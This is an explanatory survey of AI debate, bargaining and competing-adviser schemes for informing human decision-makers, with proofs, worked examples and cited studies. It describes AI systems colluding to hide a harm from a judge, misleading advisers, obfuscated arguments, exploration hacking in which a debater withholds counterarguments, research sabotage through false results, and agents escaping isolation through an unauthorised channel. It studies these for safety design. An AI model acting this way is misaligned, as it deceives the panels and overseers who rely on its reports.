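# Deliberation among rival AI systems before human decision-makers, and what it can guarantee

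## What a forum of rival AI systems is, and what counts as a guarantee

A forum of rival AI systems consists of several AI systems that argue, bargain or vote under fixed rules, in front of people who decide the matter or ratify what the systems propose. Each system acts as a delegate, which speaks for a given objective, moral theory or group of people. The judge is the person or panel who reads the exchange and gives the verdict. Researchers have proposed such forums for decisions about how to distribute resources or harm. They give much the same reason each time, which is that a human panel often cannot check what a capable system tells it, but a rival system with opposed aims may be able to and stands to gain by exposing an error. In some proposals, two systems debate before a judge. In others, several advisers compete to have a user rely on them, or delegates form a parliament that bargains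 and votes. Some writers doubt the idea and expect capable systems to settle matters among themselves.

Here, a guarantee is a claim that the outcome has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. Its value depends mostly on those assumptions. For example, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that a designer can bring about any outcome by scoring AI agents on what they report about one another, but the proof requires both that the agents hold distinct beliefs about each other and that rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit.

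### Five choices that define a forum

The designer of a forum has to decide who takes part, what each system is rewarded for, who sees the exchange, which decision rule produces the outcome, and what happens if the delegates fail to agree. Most of these choices have a precedent in the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how rules about participation, rewards, information and decisions shape what a group achieves, even when its members stay the same. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies that work to populations of AI agents. The last choice comes from bargaining theory, where the outcome without an agreement is called the disagreement point. It matters because a delegate that does well without an agreement can hold out for better terms.

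Designers make some of these choices without noticing. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) ran 40 mock assemblies in which language models drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents. One participant, an expert on digital rights, supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a source, compared with about 15% for most of the others. This happened because the software loaded the participants alphabetically by file name, so the expert always spoke first.

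A designer can set a system's reward and assigned role, but not directly its objective, which is what its behaviour promotes. For example, a system assigned the role of health adviser may have learned in training to please the panel. This is why Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI agent's preferences as unknown to the designer, along with its abilities and the information it has.

The decision rule depends on what the forum is for. Debate, bargaining and voting serve different purposes, though people often confuse them. Debate is for settling a question that has an answer. Bargaining is for dividing gains among parties who would all be better off with an agreement. Voting picks an option even though the disagreement remains. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to combine preferences,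 mostly assumes a central decision-maker who cares about combining them, while theories of bargaining propose how the players themselves should select an outcome.

Real designs mix these. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 Flemish election. AI delegates for three parties stated their positions, and a broker drawn from the largest party drafted an agreement and refined it over four rounds. The broker also received each party's Banzhaf index, a measure of how often a party's votes turn a losing coalition into a winning one, so voting power could influence the bargaining. Such a mixture is fine, but a theorem about one part does not carry over to another. For example, a proof that debate leads a judge to the truth gives no reason to expect that bargaining will divide the gains fairly.

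### A power shortage

Suppose a power shortage forces a region to choose among four plans. System H advises a human panel on public health, system I on industry and system G on the reliability of the grid. The table gives each system's utility for each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10. The panel's utility is the average of the three systems' utilities, minus 6 points for plan D if the diesel plants are harmful.

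| Outcome | H | I | G | Panel, if plants are harmless | Panel, if plants are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shut factories | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: share the cuts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: cut homes at night | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D: run old diesel plants beside a neighbouring town | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| No agreement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The systems have information the panel lacks about whether the plants are harmful. Suppose the plants are harmful. If the harm stays hidden and the panel has no reason to suspect it, the panel values D at 8 and picks D. If the panel learns of the harm, it picks B.

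Utility here means a number used to rank outcomes by how far they serve an objective. Assigning a utility to an AI system doesn't imply that it has feelings. In Bergemann and colleagues' reading, insofar as a system's choices are coherent and stable, we can represent them as if the system were maximising some function, and its "preferences" are shorthand for that pattern. Several arguments for forums compare such functions. For instance, the case for competing advisers relies on market alignment, the condition that a user's utility lies close to a non-negative weighted combination of the advisers' utilities.

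Averaging the three columns also assumes that a point for H is worth the same as a point for I, which nothing in the systems' behaviour establishes. *The Hard Part Is ∆* (Hughes and Nguyen, 2026), a study of how an AI system should handle clashes between values, recommends that designers fix the conversion in advance and log it. For example, if one moral theory scores the options from −2 to 6 and another from 10 to 70, both sets of scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 before anyone weighs them. Others can then inspect how the scores are compared, but the conversion is still somebody's choice.

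### Facts, values and staged disagreement

Air measurements and hospital records could settle a dispute between H and I over whether the diesel plants harm the town, but no measurement could settle whether factories or homes should lose power. To tell the two kinds of dispute apart, Hughes and Nguyen propose testing whether better measurement would make the conflict disappear. They would run the case again with improved evidence and narrower ranges of uncertainty, and check whether the measures in use track the values they stand for. They would repair the measurement if the conflict disappears, and ask whoever has the authority to make an explicit rule if it persists or the case is doubtful.

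Many disputes involve both questions of fact and judgements of value. Whether the plants foul the air is a question of fact, but the panel's decision to deduct 6 points for it rather than 1 is a judgement of value. A forum may do better to hear the two separately. Törnberg recommends something similar for scientific publishing by AI agents, where reviewers would assess whether the evidence supports a claim separately from how much attention the claim deserves.

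Agreement among the delegates may be a sign of success on a question of fact, but on a question of value it can be a defect, because it can hide a trade-off that the panel needs to see. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, calls this artificial consensus and attributes part of it to having one language model play all the parts, a common practice in research on AI deliberation.

That practice can remove the opposition altogether. In the constitutional assemblies of Ricaud and Galushko, a single model family played every character in a session, and half of the sessions included an adversary, the "Hegemon". The Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions in one of the six families, but for every provision in two others. In those two, its opening proposals already read like those of the cooperative characters, so its agreement was not a result of the debate.

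Van Mulders and colleagues trained their delegates because they judged prompted characters too fragile to hold a party line. They first tuned a model on answers in each party's voice, taken from its manifesto. They argue that imitation alone leaves the model's tendency towards neutrality intact, so they added a round of training that rewarded the partisan answer over a neutral or opposing one. This brings the delegates somewhat closer to real rivals, but they all still come from the same base model.

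In Sela's 120 deliberations on child welfare and housing, seven evaluators read a debate and ranked three options, each under a prompt that assigned it a value such as security or simplicity. When a different small model played each evaluator, a measure of how concentrated first choices were on one option fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing. Not all of the added variety was honest disagreement. Of three evaluators with the same security prompt, one kept to established methods, while another often drifted into arguments about performance. Both sides reasoned faithfully from their assigned values in only about half of the value conflicts that Sela expected.

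None of these experiments uses systems that different developers trained to pursue opposing goals. Sela's models come from different organisations, but a prompt supplies their values. This matters for two reasons. If the delegates share an underlying model, any fact missing from that model is missing from all of them, however much they argue. And a delegate that is only playing a role has not been trained to favour an outcome, so its candour is weak evidence that a system with such training would be candid.

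### How groups of AI systems fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. In one of their experiments, two models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. Unspecialised models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on American rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. This pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations.

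They define conflict more narrowly than disagreement, as an outcome among agents with partly opposed objectives where another outcome would make at least one agent better off and none worse off. They cite a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models of the time kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

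Collusion in a forum is unwanted coordination among the systems that benefits them at the expense of the people the forum serves. Systems can collude without secret messages or intent, because each may learn separately that holding back benefits it. Hammond and colleagues point out that many safety proposals depend on systems having different objectives, and that collusion undermines these proposals. A forum needs delegates that can cooperate well enough to reach a deal but will not cooperate to keep things from the judge, and the same abilities may enable both kinds of cooperation.

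Seven risk factors can cause these failures. The first is private information (information asymmetries), which the panel faces over the diesel plants. Trouble with commitment and trust can block deals that would benefit everyone. Network effects spread a small error through a group, while destabilising dynamics arise when systems keep adapting to one another. Selection pressures in training or in the market can favour bad dispositions. Emergent agency occurs when a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has. The last factor, multi-agent security, covers new openings for attack.

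### Four grades of assurance

Much of the theory concerns equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that a configuration in AI systems can sustain itself, with no part gaining by a change, and still be pathological from the human point of view.

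A worst-case proof shows that a property holds whatever the participants do, so it does not need to assume equilibrium. Some of these proofs are nearly trivial, such as counting votes to show that a lone dissenter could not defeat any provision in the assemblies of Ricaud and Galushko, where six characters voted by majority. Game theory provides a deeper example in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who adopts an equilibrium strategy in such a game secures at least a certain payoff, even if the opponent departs from equilibrium. But this guarantee covers only the player's payoff, so a judge who relies on the contest needs a separate argument that players win by telling the truth.

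Proof at equilibrium is weaker, since it covers only participants who have settled into such strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, which needs other claims as well. The argument requires that training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, and that at any such equilibrium the system errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. It also requires that the error rate in deployment stays below a somewhat larger ε, and that errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in the setting concerned. Mathematics might establish the bound on errors at equilibrium, but the other claims concern a particular system in a particular setting and must be tested.

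Tests yield experimental regularities, which hold for the models and tasks tested but may not hold for others. For example, Sela found that giving less weight to evaluators whose reasoning strayed from their assigned values reduced the concentration of first choices in the child welfare scenario from 46.1% to 40.8%, but raised the concentration in the housing scenario from 22.9% to 26.6%. As Törnberg notes, an experiment can assess whether agents adhere to a specified objective but cannot determine whether the objective is legitimate, and more data would not change that.

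Procedural assurance covers how the forum reached its decision but does not guarantee anything about the result. It includes a complete record, a known origin for each contribution and a route of appeal. A fluent system can produce a plausible account of a trade-off it never weighed, so Hughes and Nguyen ask for fixed fields, such as the rule applied and the value sacrificed, instead of a free-form explanation. The record-keeper also needs checking, because in Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies the supposedly neutral secretary, itself a language model, misreported some of the votes.

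A record covers only the channels its designers know about. Törnberg opens with an incident from July 2026 involving some 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

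## The case for debate before a human judge

Advocates of AI debate hope a contest between two systems will let a human judge settle questions the judge could not work out alone. To win, each system exposes the other's errors, so the judge needs to understand only the last point on which they disagree.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate before a human judge at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, but neither system has to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper presents as something to test in each setting,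 not as a theorem.

Suppose someone asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The debate follows one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, and a system that switches its answer to Hawaii halfway through loses.

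Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. A system trained this way learns which answers survive a challenge, so it can later give its answer without a debate. A forum would instead hold a live debate about the decision itself, so it needs systems that still try to win after training.

### What a weak judge can settle

The main theoretical argument treats the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short written proof that such a judge can check. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more. Irving and colleagues show that a polynomial-time judge can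 decide any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally.

A small game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice claims that some repair schedule keeps a hospital's lights on no matter which of two power lines fails.

| | North line fails | South line fails |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | lit | dark |
| Schedule 2 | lit | lit |

Alice picks a schedule, Bob picks the line that fails, and the judge checks that one case. Alice wins by picking schedule 2, because Bob has no reply that leaves the hospital dark. If schedule 2 also left the hospital dark when the south line failed, her claim would be false, and Bob could win whichever schedule she picked. So if both players are strong, the judge can learn whether Alice's claim is true by checking one case instead of the whole table.

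In a written proof, Alice would have to cover every line that might fail. That is easy with two lines, but the lines multiply when the choices alternate many times. Twenty alternating choices between two options lead to more than a million possible endings, while the judge of a debate follows only one path of twenty moves.

The same idea works for counting. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a very large number. Bob says she is wrong, so she must state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For numbers of 100 binary digits this takes about 100 rounds, though the range contains more than 10^30 numbers.

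Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error, and neither assumption holds for real systems and people. Their one experiment used as its judge an image classifier that recognised 59.4% of handwritten digits from six random pixels. When an honest agent and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, but on only 74.4% if it did not.

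A human judge has limited time, so it also matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this in queries, each of which reads one bit of the question or the transcript. Suppose the answer is the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 queries: log₂ s to read which gate was chosen, one to read its output and two to read its inputs.

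The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, any protocol needs at least log₂ n queries. Letting the judge pick queries at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this minimum only to log₂ n − 3. The paper also proves that the questions a judge can decide with a number of queries proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly extended version of PSPACE, so the judge can decide any question that efficient debate can settle while reading very little.

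For a question of a million bits, the minimum is log₂ n, or about 20 queries. The paper gives this figure for problems of any complexity, but if checking the answer takes n² gates, a trillion in this case, the upper bound is about 43. That is still tiny, although the debaters again have unlimited computing power, and reading a bit is much simpler than judging whether a study is sound. The paper leaves open whether the bound holds when the debaters' computing power is limited, and how queries to human judgement would change it.

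### Debate with limited computing power

An honest system may know the right answer and still be unable to do the enormous computation that the 2018 proof requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs far less. Because two systems compete, the protocols also work when the computation has to consult something that nobody can write out as a program, such as a person's opinion. Several famous theorems about checking a powerful system's claims fail in that case.

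In the simplest version, A writes out the whole computation, B points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. This version assumes that a human would answer the same question the same way every time. The more realistic version allows the answers to vary.

One of the paper's examples is a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review follows a long plan, and some steps call for judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. System A claims that the plan leads to "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds, and system B disputes this. Each step then goes as follows:

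1. A states the probability that the step comes out "yes", given the steps before it. For instance, it may put the chance that a human would find a flaw in a particular study at 0.75.
2. The two sides each supply a random number between 0 and 1, using copies of the systems that can't communicate. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.70 and 0.55 give 0.25. As long as one side draws its number at random, the result is random too, and the other side can't steer it.
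3. The step counts as "yes" if the result is no higher than A's probability. Here 0.25 is below 0.75, so the review records a flaw.
4. B may stop the debate if it thinks A's probability is wrong. The judge then puts this one question to human raters many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with A's figure. If the two are too far apart, A loses. Otherwise B loses.

If B never stops the debate, the last step determines the verdict. B has a reason to stop it when A's figure is badly wrong, because B will then win, and a reason to let it continue when the figure is accurate.

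Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when the claim is true, an honest A wins with a probability of at least 3/5, whatever B does (completeness). When the claim is false, an honest B limits A's probability of winning to at most 2/5 (soundness). Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens this modest margin. About 130 independent debates would raise 3/5 to roughly 99%.

The proof needs one more condition, because small errors can add up. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each practically certain, and fails if any step fails. If A understates the probability of each step by only 0.1 percentage points, the calculated chance that the whole argument holds falls from nearly 100% to about 37%, even though no single figure looks wrong. The Lipschitz condition limits this effect. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes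 the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. A low K means that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in human judgement.

The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K. The protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge draw r = 192 d² ln 100 samples. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million. The judge needs this many samples to detect an error of 1/(4d), about 0.17 percentage points. With K = 10, the judge would need about 2 billion.

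A person who worked through the whole plan once would make at most one judgement per step. With these constants, then, debate saves human effort only for arguments with more than about 20 million steps. The result shows how the required human effort grows, but does not estimate how much an actual panel would need. The authors also checked the theorem by computer, in the proof language Lean. That check, described in *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, covers the protocol's correctness and the number of queries but not its use of memory. The constants in the computer-checked version differ from those in the paper, and the authors advise readers to trust the computer-checked ones if in doubt.

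Two other assumptions matter more for a forum. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements very accurately, and a human with enough time must be able to check the complete argument. An AI system may reach a correct conclusion by reasoning that it can't set out in steps a human could check, and the protocol doesn't apply in that case.

### Obfuscated arguments and the reply to them

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work. The 2018 version of debate is attractive partly because a debater can avoid this by breaking a claim into smaller claims and defending only the one that its opponent challenges. But a dishonest debater can exploit this shortcut by making an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters.

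Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains one. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater would need to find a factor to say which. The dishonest debater therefore wins if the rules award the debate to a side whose opponent can't locate the flaw.

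*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each subclaim is true, without finding the flaw. The prover then chooses which subclaim to examine further. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. To score, the prover would have to show that one of these probabilities is badly wrong without knowing which subclaim is false.

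The prover scores by predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the supporting subclaims imply only 0.6. If the prover said 0.9 was too high, it gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight for that round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover said 0.9 was too low, it loses that amount. In the last round, the comparison is with a human judgement instead of another estimate. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

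Later rounds count for more, so that a prover who has told the truth throughout can make up its earlier losses. An estimator that gives a true claim a low probability can either keep giving low probabilities until the human judgement shows they were wrong, or correct itself along the way and be penalised for the inconsistency.

This only works if the estimator can't spread small errors across many subclaims to make the conclusion wrong. Suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, and all ten are true. The estimator can give each one a 90% probability but correlate them so that exactly one is always false. The conclusion then has a probability of zero, although each estimate is only 10 points off. To rule this out, the protocol requires the argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability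 at most ρε. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10. The paper's example of a more stable argument is a claim about what most studies of a drug found. If two thirds favour the drug, ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

Completeness here means that a prover who can answer all the subclaims correctly, and has a stable argument, earns an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d rounds of breaking claims down, whatever the estimator does. Soundness means that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average score to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error η. Soundness doesn't need stability. A prover with only unstable arguments loses even when it is right, which the authors describe as erring on the side of safety. Whether this is safe in a forum depends on who has the burden of proof. If the panel will run the diesel plants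 unless someone proves them harmful, it isn't safe to reject a correct but unstable argument that they are.

The authors use these two results to derive a guarantee for equilibria in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator adapts to it. Near any such equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that nearly all the questions have stable arguments that it can answer. This probability is an average over many questions, and the authors say they don't prove that the judge can tell who is right on each one. The guarantee is therefore less reassuring for a forum that meets to settle a single question than for a developer who trains a system on millions.

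The computation required is also greater than it first appears. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest prover may earn as little as 1/4,096. To tell honest provers from dishonest ones, η must be smaller than that, so 1/η² is over 16 million. The bound on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η² and with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. Under the theorem, however, the estimator's computation no longer depends on how hard the hidden flaw is to find.

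Moreover, it proves only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. Nobody could run that procedure, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version. That is a reason to use the current statement of the theorem, and perhaps to wait for others to check it.

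### From a theorem to a safety case

A theorem about equilibrium bears on only one of the four claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper considers the risk that a somewhat superhuman system, used by an AI company for its own research, might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. One copy of the system answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, after which the company resets the data centre.

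The claims have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game | Empirical | Evidence that the system isn't holding back winning arguments |
| 2. Near such an equilibrium, the system errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | Proved for prover-estimator debate, under its assumptions | Stable arguments and reliable human judgements, both empirical |
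| 3. Continued training keeps the error rate in use below ε | Proved in part, for a perfect training signal | Whether debate supplies a good enough signal, which is empirical |
| 4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Empirical | The setting in which the company uses the system |

The first claim may be the hardest to establish. A system that doesn't want to change can avoid trying certain strategies during training, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In the sketch's example, a debater withholds good counterarguments because it doesn't want humans to know about them. One proposed test is to freeze the prover and train its opponent further. If the prover's score hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. But the authors say they don't currently know how to get robust guarantees of this kind, and they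 don't think a strong safety argument based on the sketch is possible yet.

The third claim draws on a mathematical result about systems that keep learning while in use. If the training signal is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows with the damage that one bad decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training. Over T decisions, the total loss grows only with the square root of T, so the average loss per decision shrinks. This is why the fourth claim requires low stakes. The company can tolerate a few false research results, find them and retrain, but a region that runs harmful diesel plants beside a town can't undo the exposure by retraining its advisers.

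### Debaters that care only about winning

All these proofs assume that the debaters' only stake is the verdict. In the power shortage, suppose the plants are harmful and the panel doesn't know it. One debater argues for plan B, which shares the cuts, and another for plan D, which runs the plants. If the harm stays hidden, the panel picks D and the debater for B loses, so that debater gains by revealing the harm. If the plants were harmless, the same debater might invent some harm, but the debater for D would then gain by refuting it.

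The systems H, I and G, by contrast, care about what happens, and each values D at 8 and B at 6. If H argues for B and reveals the harm, it wins the debate but gets the outcome it likes less. If H also values winning at w points, it gets w + 6 by revealing the harm and 8 by staying silent, so it reveals the harm only if w is more than 2. Replacing H with I or G doesn't help, because either would lose the same 2 points. All three can stay silent without a secret agreement, though collusion would make matters worse.

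The contest is no longer zero-sum. If H and I debate, their utilities from the outcome add up to 16 under D and 12 under B, so both lose when the truth comes out. The guarantees in this section then don't cover what the panel will hear. Even if training rewarded H only for winning, H might still end up caring about the outcome. A debater that keeps quiet about the plants to protect plan D is doing much the same as one that holds back counterarguments in the safety case. So the debaters in a forum should probably not be systems that have a stake in the outcome. H, I and G could state what they want, while separate systems, trained only to win, argue about the facts.

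Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater that wants to win can still pursue a hidden aim through its choice among winning arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. It offers proofs in which a judge questions a single system, so a rival's motives do not matter. These proofs work if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, or if the answers follow a simple mathematical pattern (a low-degree polynomial). The first condition resembles stability, and it is unclear how many real policy questions would meet it.

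Debate works best on questions of fact, such as whether the plants will harm the town, where two opposed systems can narrow their dispute to one measurement or hospital record that the panel can check. How heavily to weigh that harm is a value judgement. If the panel deducts less than 2 points for it, D remains the best plan, and if it deducts more, B is better. The safety case sketch excludes value judgements. Doubly-efficient debate includes human judgement but treats the raters' answers as correct by definition. Debaters could therefore predict how many points the panel would deduct, or point out that deducting 6 points is inconsistent with how it treated a similar town last year. The panel would still have to decide which of the two judgements to change.

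## The case for competition between rival advisers

Systems H, I and G have preferences about what the panel does, so the guarantees for debate don't cover them. Economists have long studied advisers who, like these, want to steer a decision. Some of their results support the claim that a person can do well with several misaligned advisers if they are biased in different directions.

### What a single biased adviser reveals

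Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, describes one informed adviser and one receiver who must act. The adviser commits in advance to a rule for what it will report in each state of the world. It can't break the rule, but the rule can mix true reports with false ones. The receiver knows the rule, hears the report, works out how likely each state now is and chooses the best action.

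Suppose only G advises the panel, and the panel thinks the diesel plants are as likely to be harmful as harmless. Without advice, plan D is worth 5 on average, so the panel picks B, which is worth 6. G commits to report "harmless" whenever the plants are harmless, and half the time when they are harmful. When the panel hears "harmless", it puts the chance of harm at one third, which makes D worth 6, the same as B. If the panel breaks ties in G's favour, it picks D three quarters of the time. G's average utility rises from 6 to 7.5, while the panel's stays at 6. An honest adviser would have raised the panel's to 7.

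Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a limit on how much a receiver can gain from such an adviser. In their model, the receiver guesses the answers to n yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess, while the adviser scores a point for each guess of "yes". Let R₀ be the receiver's average score from prior beliefs alone. When the adviser uses a rule that is best for itself, the receiver averages at most (n + R₀)/2. Since R₀ is at least n/2, this is at most 1.5 times R₀. An honest adviser could give the receiver all n points, which can be up to twice R₀.

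The proof starts by bounding the sum of the two scores. If the true answer is "yes", a guess of "yes" earns both sides a point, but if it is "no", only one of them can score. The adviser can always secure a good part of the total by drawing a second, imaginary set of answers from the prior and showing the receiver both sets without saying which is true. The receiver then loses nothing by guessing "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The adviser's best rule must earn it at least as much as this method does, so the receiver can get at most the rest of the total.

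With ten questions and R₀ = 6, for example, the ceiling is 8. The receiver often gets less. If the answers are independent, the adviser's best rule leaves the receiver exactly at R₀, just as G's rule left the panel at 6. The largest gain Yachbes and Tardos show is a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26, in an example with six questions. They prove the 3/2 bound only for this guessing game.

### Adding a rival

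Advisers have less room to mislead if they can withhold facts but can't forge them. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) and found that a sophisticated decision-maker, who knows what an adviser wants and what it could prove, may not need a rival adviser, because she can assume that any fact the adviser withholds would hurt its case. Competition doesn't always make up for a lack of sophistication, but it can if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, as those of H and I are over factories and homes.

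Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) compared competing advisers with colluding ones in Bayesian persuasion. As Yachbes and Tardos summarise the result, competition yields outcomes at least as informative as collusion under certain conditions. The two can also be equally informative. If H, I and G colluded, they would choose the rule that G chose alone. If they compete, there is an equilibrium in which G uses that rule and H and I add nothing, because any further information would make the panel run the plants less often, which none of the three wants.

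### Market alignment

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give a condition on the advisers' preferences under which competition does help. They study a user who must choose an action without seeing the state of the world. She has some information about it, and the advisers share some information that she lacks. The game goes as follows:

1. Each adviser commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how it will continue any conversation. This represents a company that trains a model and deploys it with fixed weights.
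2. The user sees these rules and decides how to question the advisers.
3. She talks to each adviser privately for a fixed number of rounds.
4. She acts. Everyone then gets a utility between 0 and 1 that depends on her action and the state.

Market alignment with error ε requires non-negative weights w₁, …, wₖ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state y

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

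where Uᵢ is the utility of adviser i and u is the user's. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as they exist.

In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model's utility is higher for better treatments, but also includes a bonus for its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and the bonus is 3 points. Averaging the three utilities gives every drug 1 extra point. The constant c removes that point, so the average matches the doctor's utility exactly, although no single model's utility does.

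This works because every treatment has a sponsor. If the best treatment were rest, which no company sells, the average would put it 1 point too low compared with the drugs. The best choice of c would then leave an error of half a point.

Market alignment could also arise by accident. Suppose each developer tries to match the user's utility but makes random errors. These errors tend to cancel out as advisers are added. By the paper's formula, with four actions and two states, 289 advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. But the errors have to be independent, which is doubtful for models that learn from similar data.

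### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in what the user does and what she could learn from a perfectly aligned adviser.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Her utility in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the advisers and responds optimally | A perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best action | At least what an aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε |
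| States her beliefs honestly and picks better actions more often, but not always | Her information and the advisers' information are substitutes | At least what full information would give her, minus 2ε and two further losses |
| Tests all the advisers, then uses only the best one | None about the information | At least what an aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε |

The proof of the first result is short. Any adviser could switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user would then learn her best action and take it, no matter which adviser had switched. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching, so the switch wouldn't raise the weighted sum of their utilities. Apart from the constant, that sum stays within ε of the user's own utility, so in equilibrium she loses at most 2ε compared with learning her best action.

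This argument fails if even an aligned adviser could tell her only part of what she needs. Her action would then depend on which adviser had switched, because the information from the remaining advisers would differ in each case. The third result avoids this problem by having her use only one adviser. If her current outcome is poor, any adviser can get her to choose it by offering the aligned rule. It has a reason to do so even though being chosen brings no reward, because its goals depend on how she acts.

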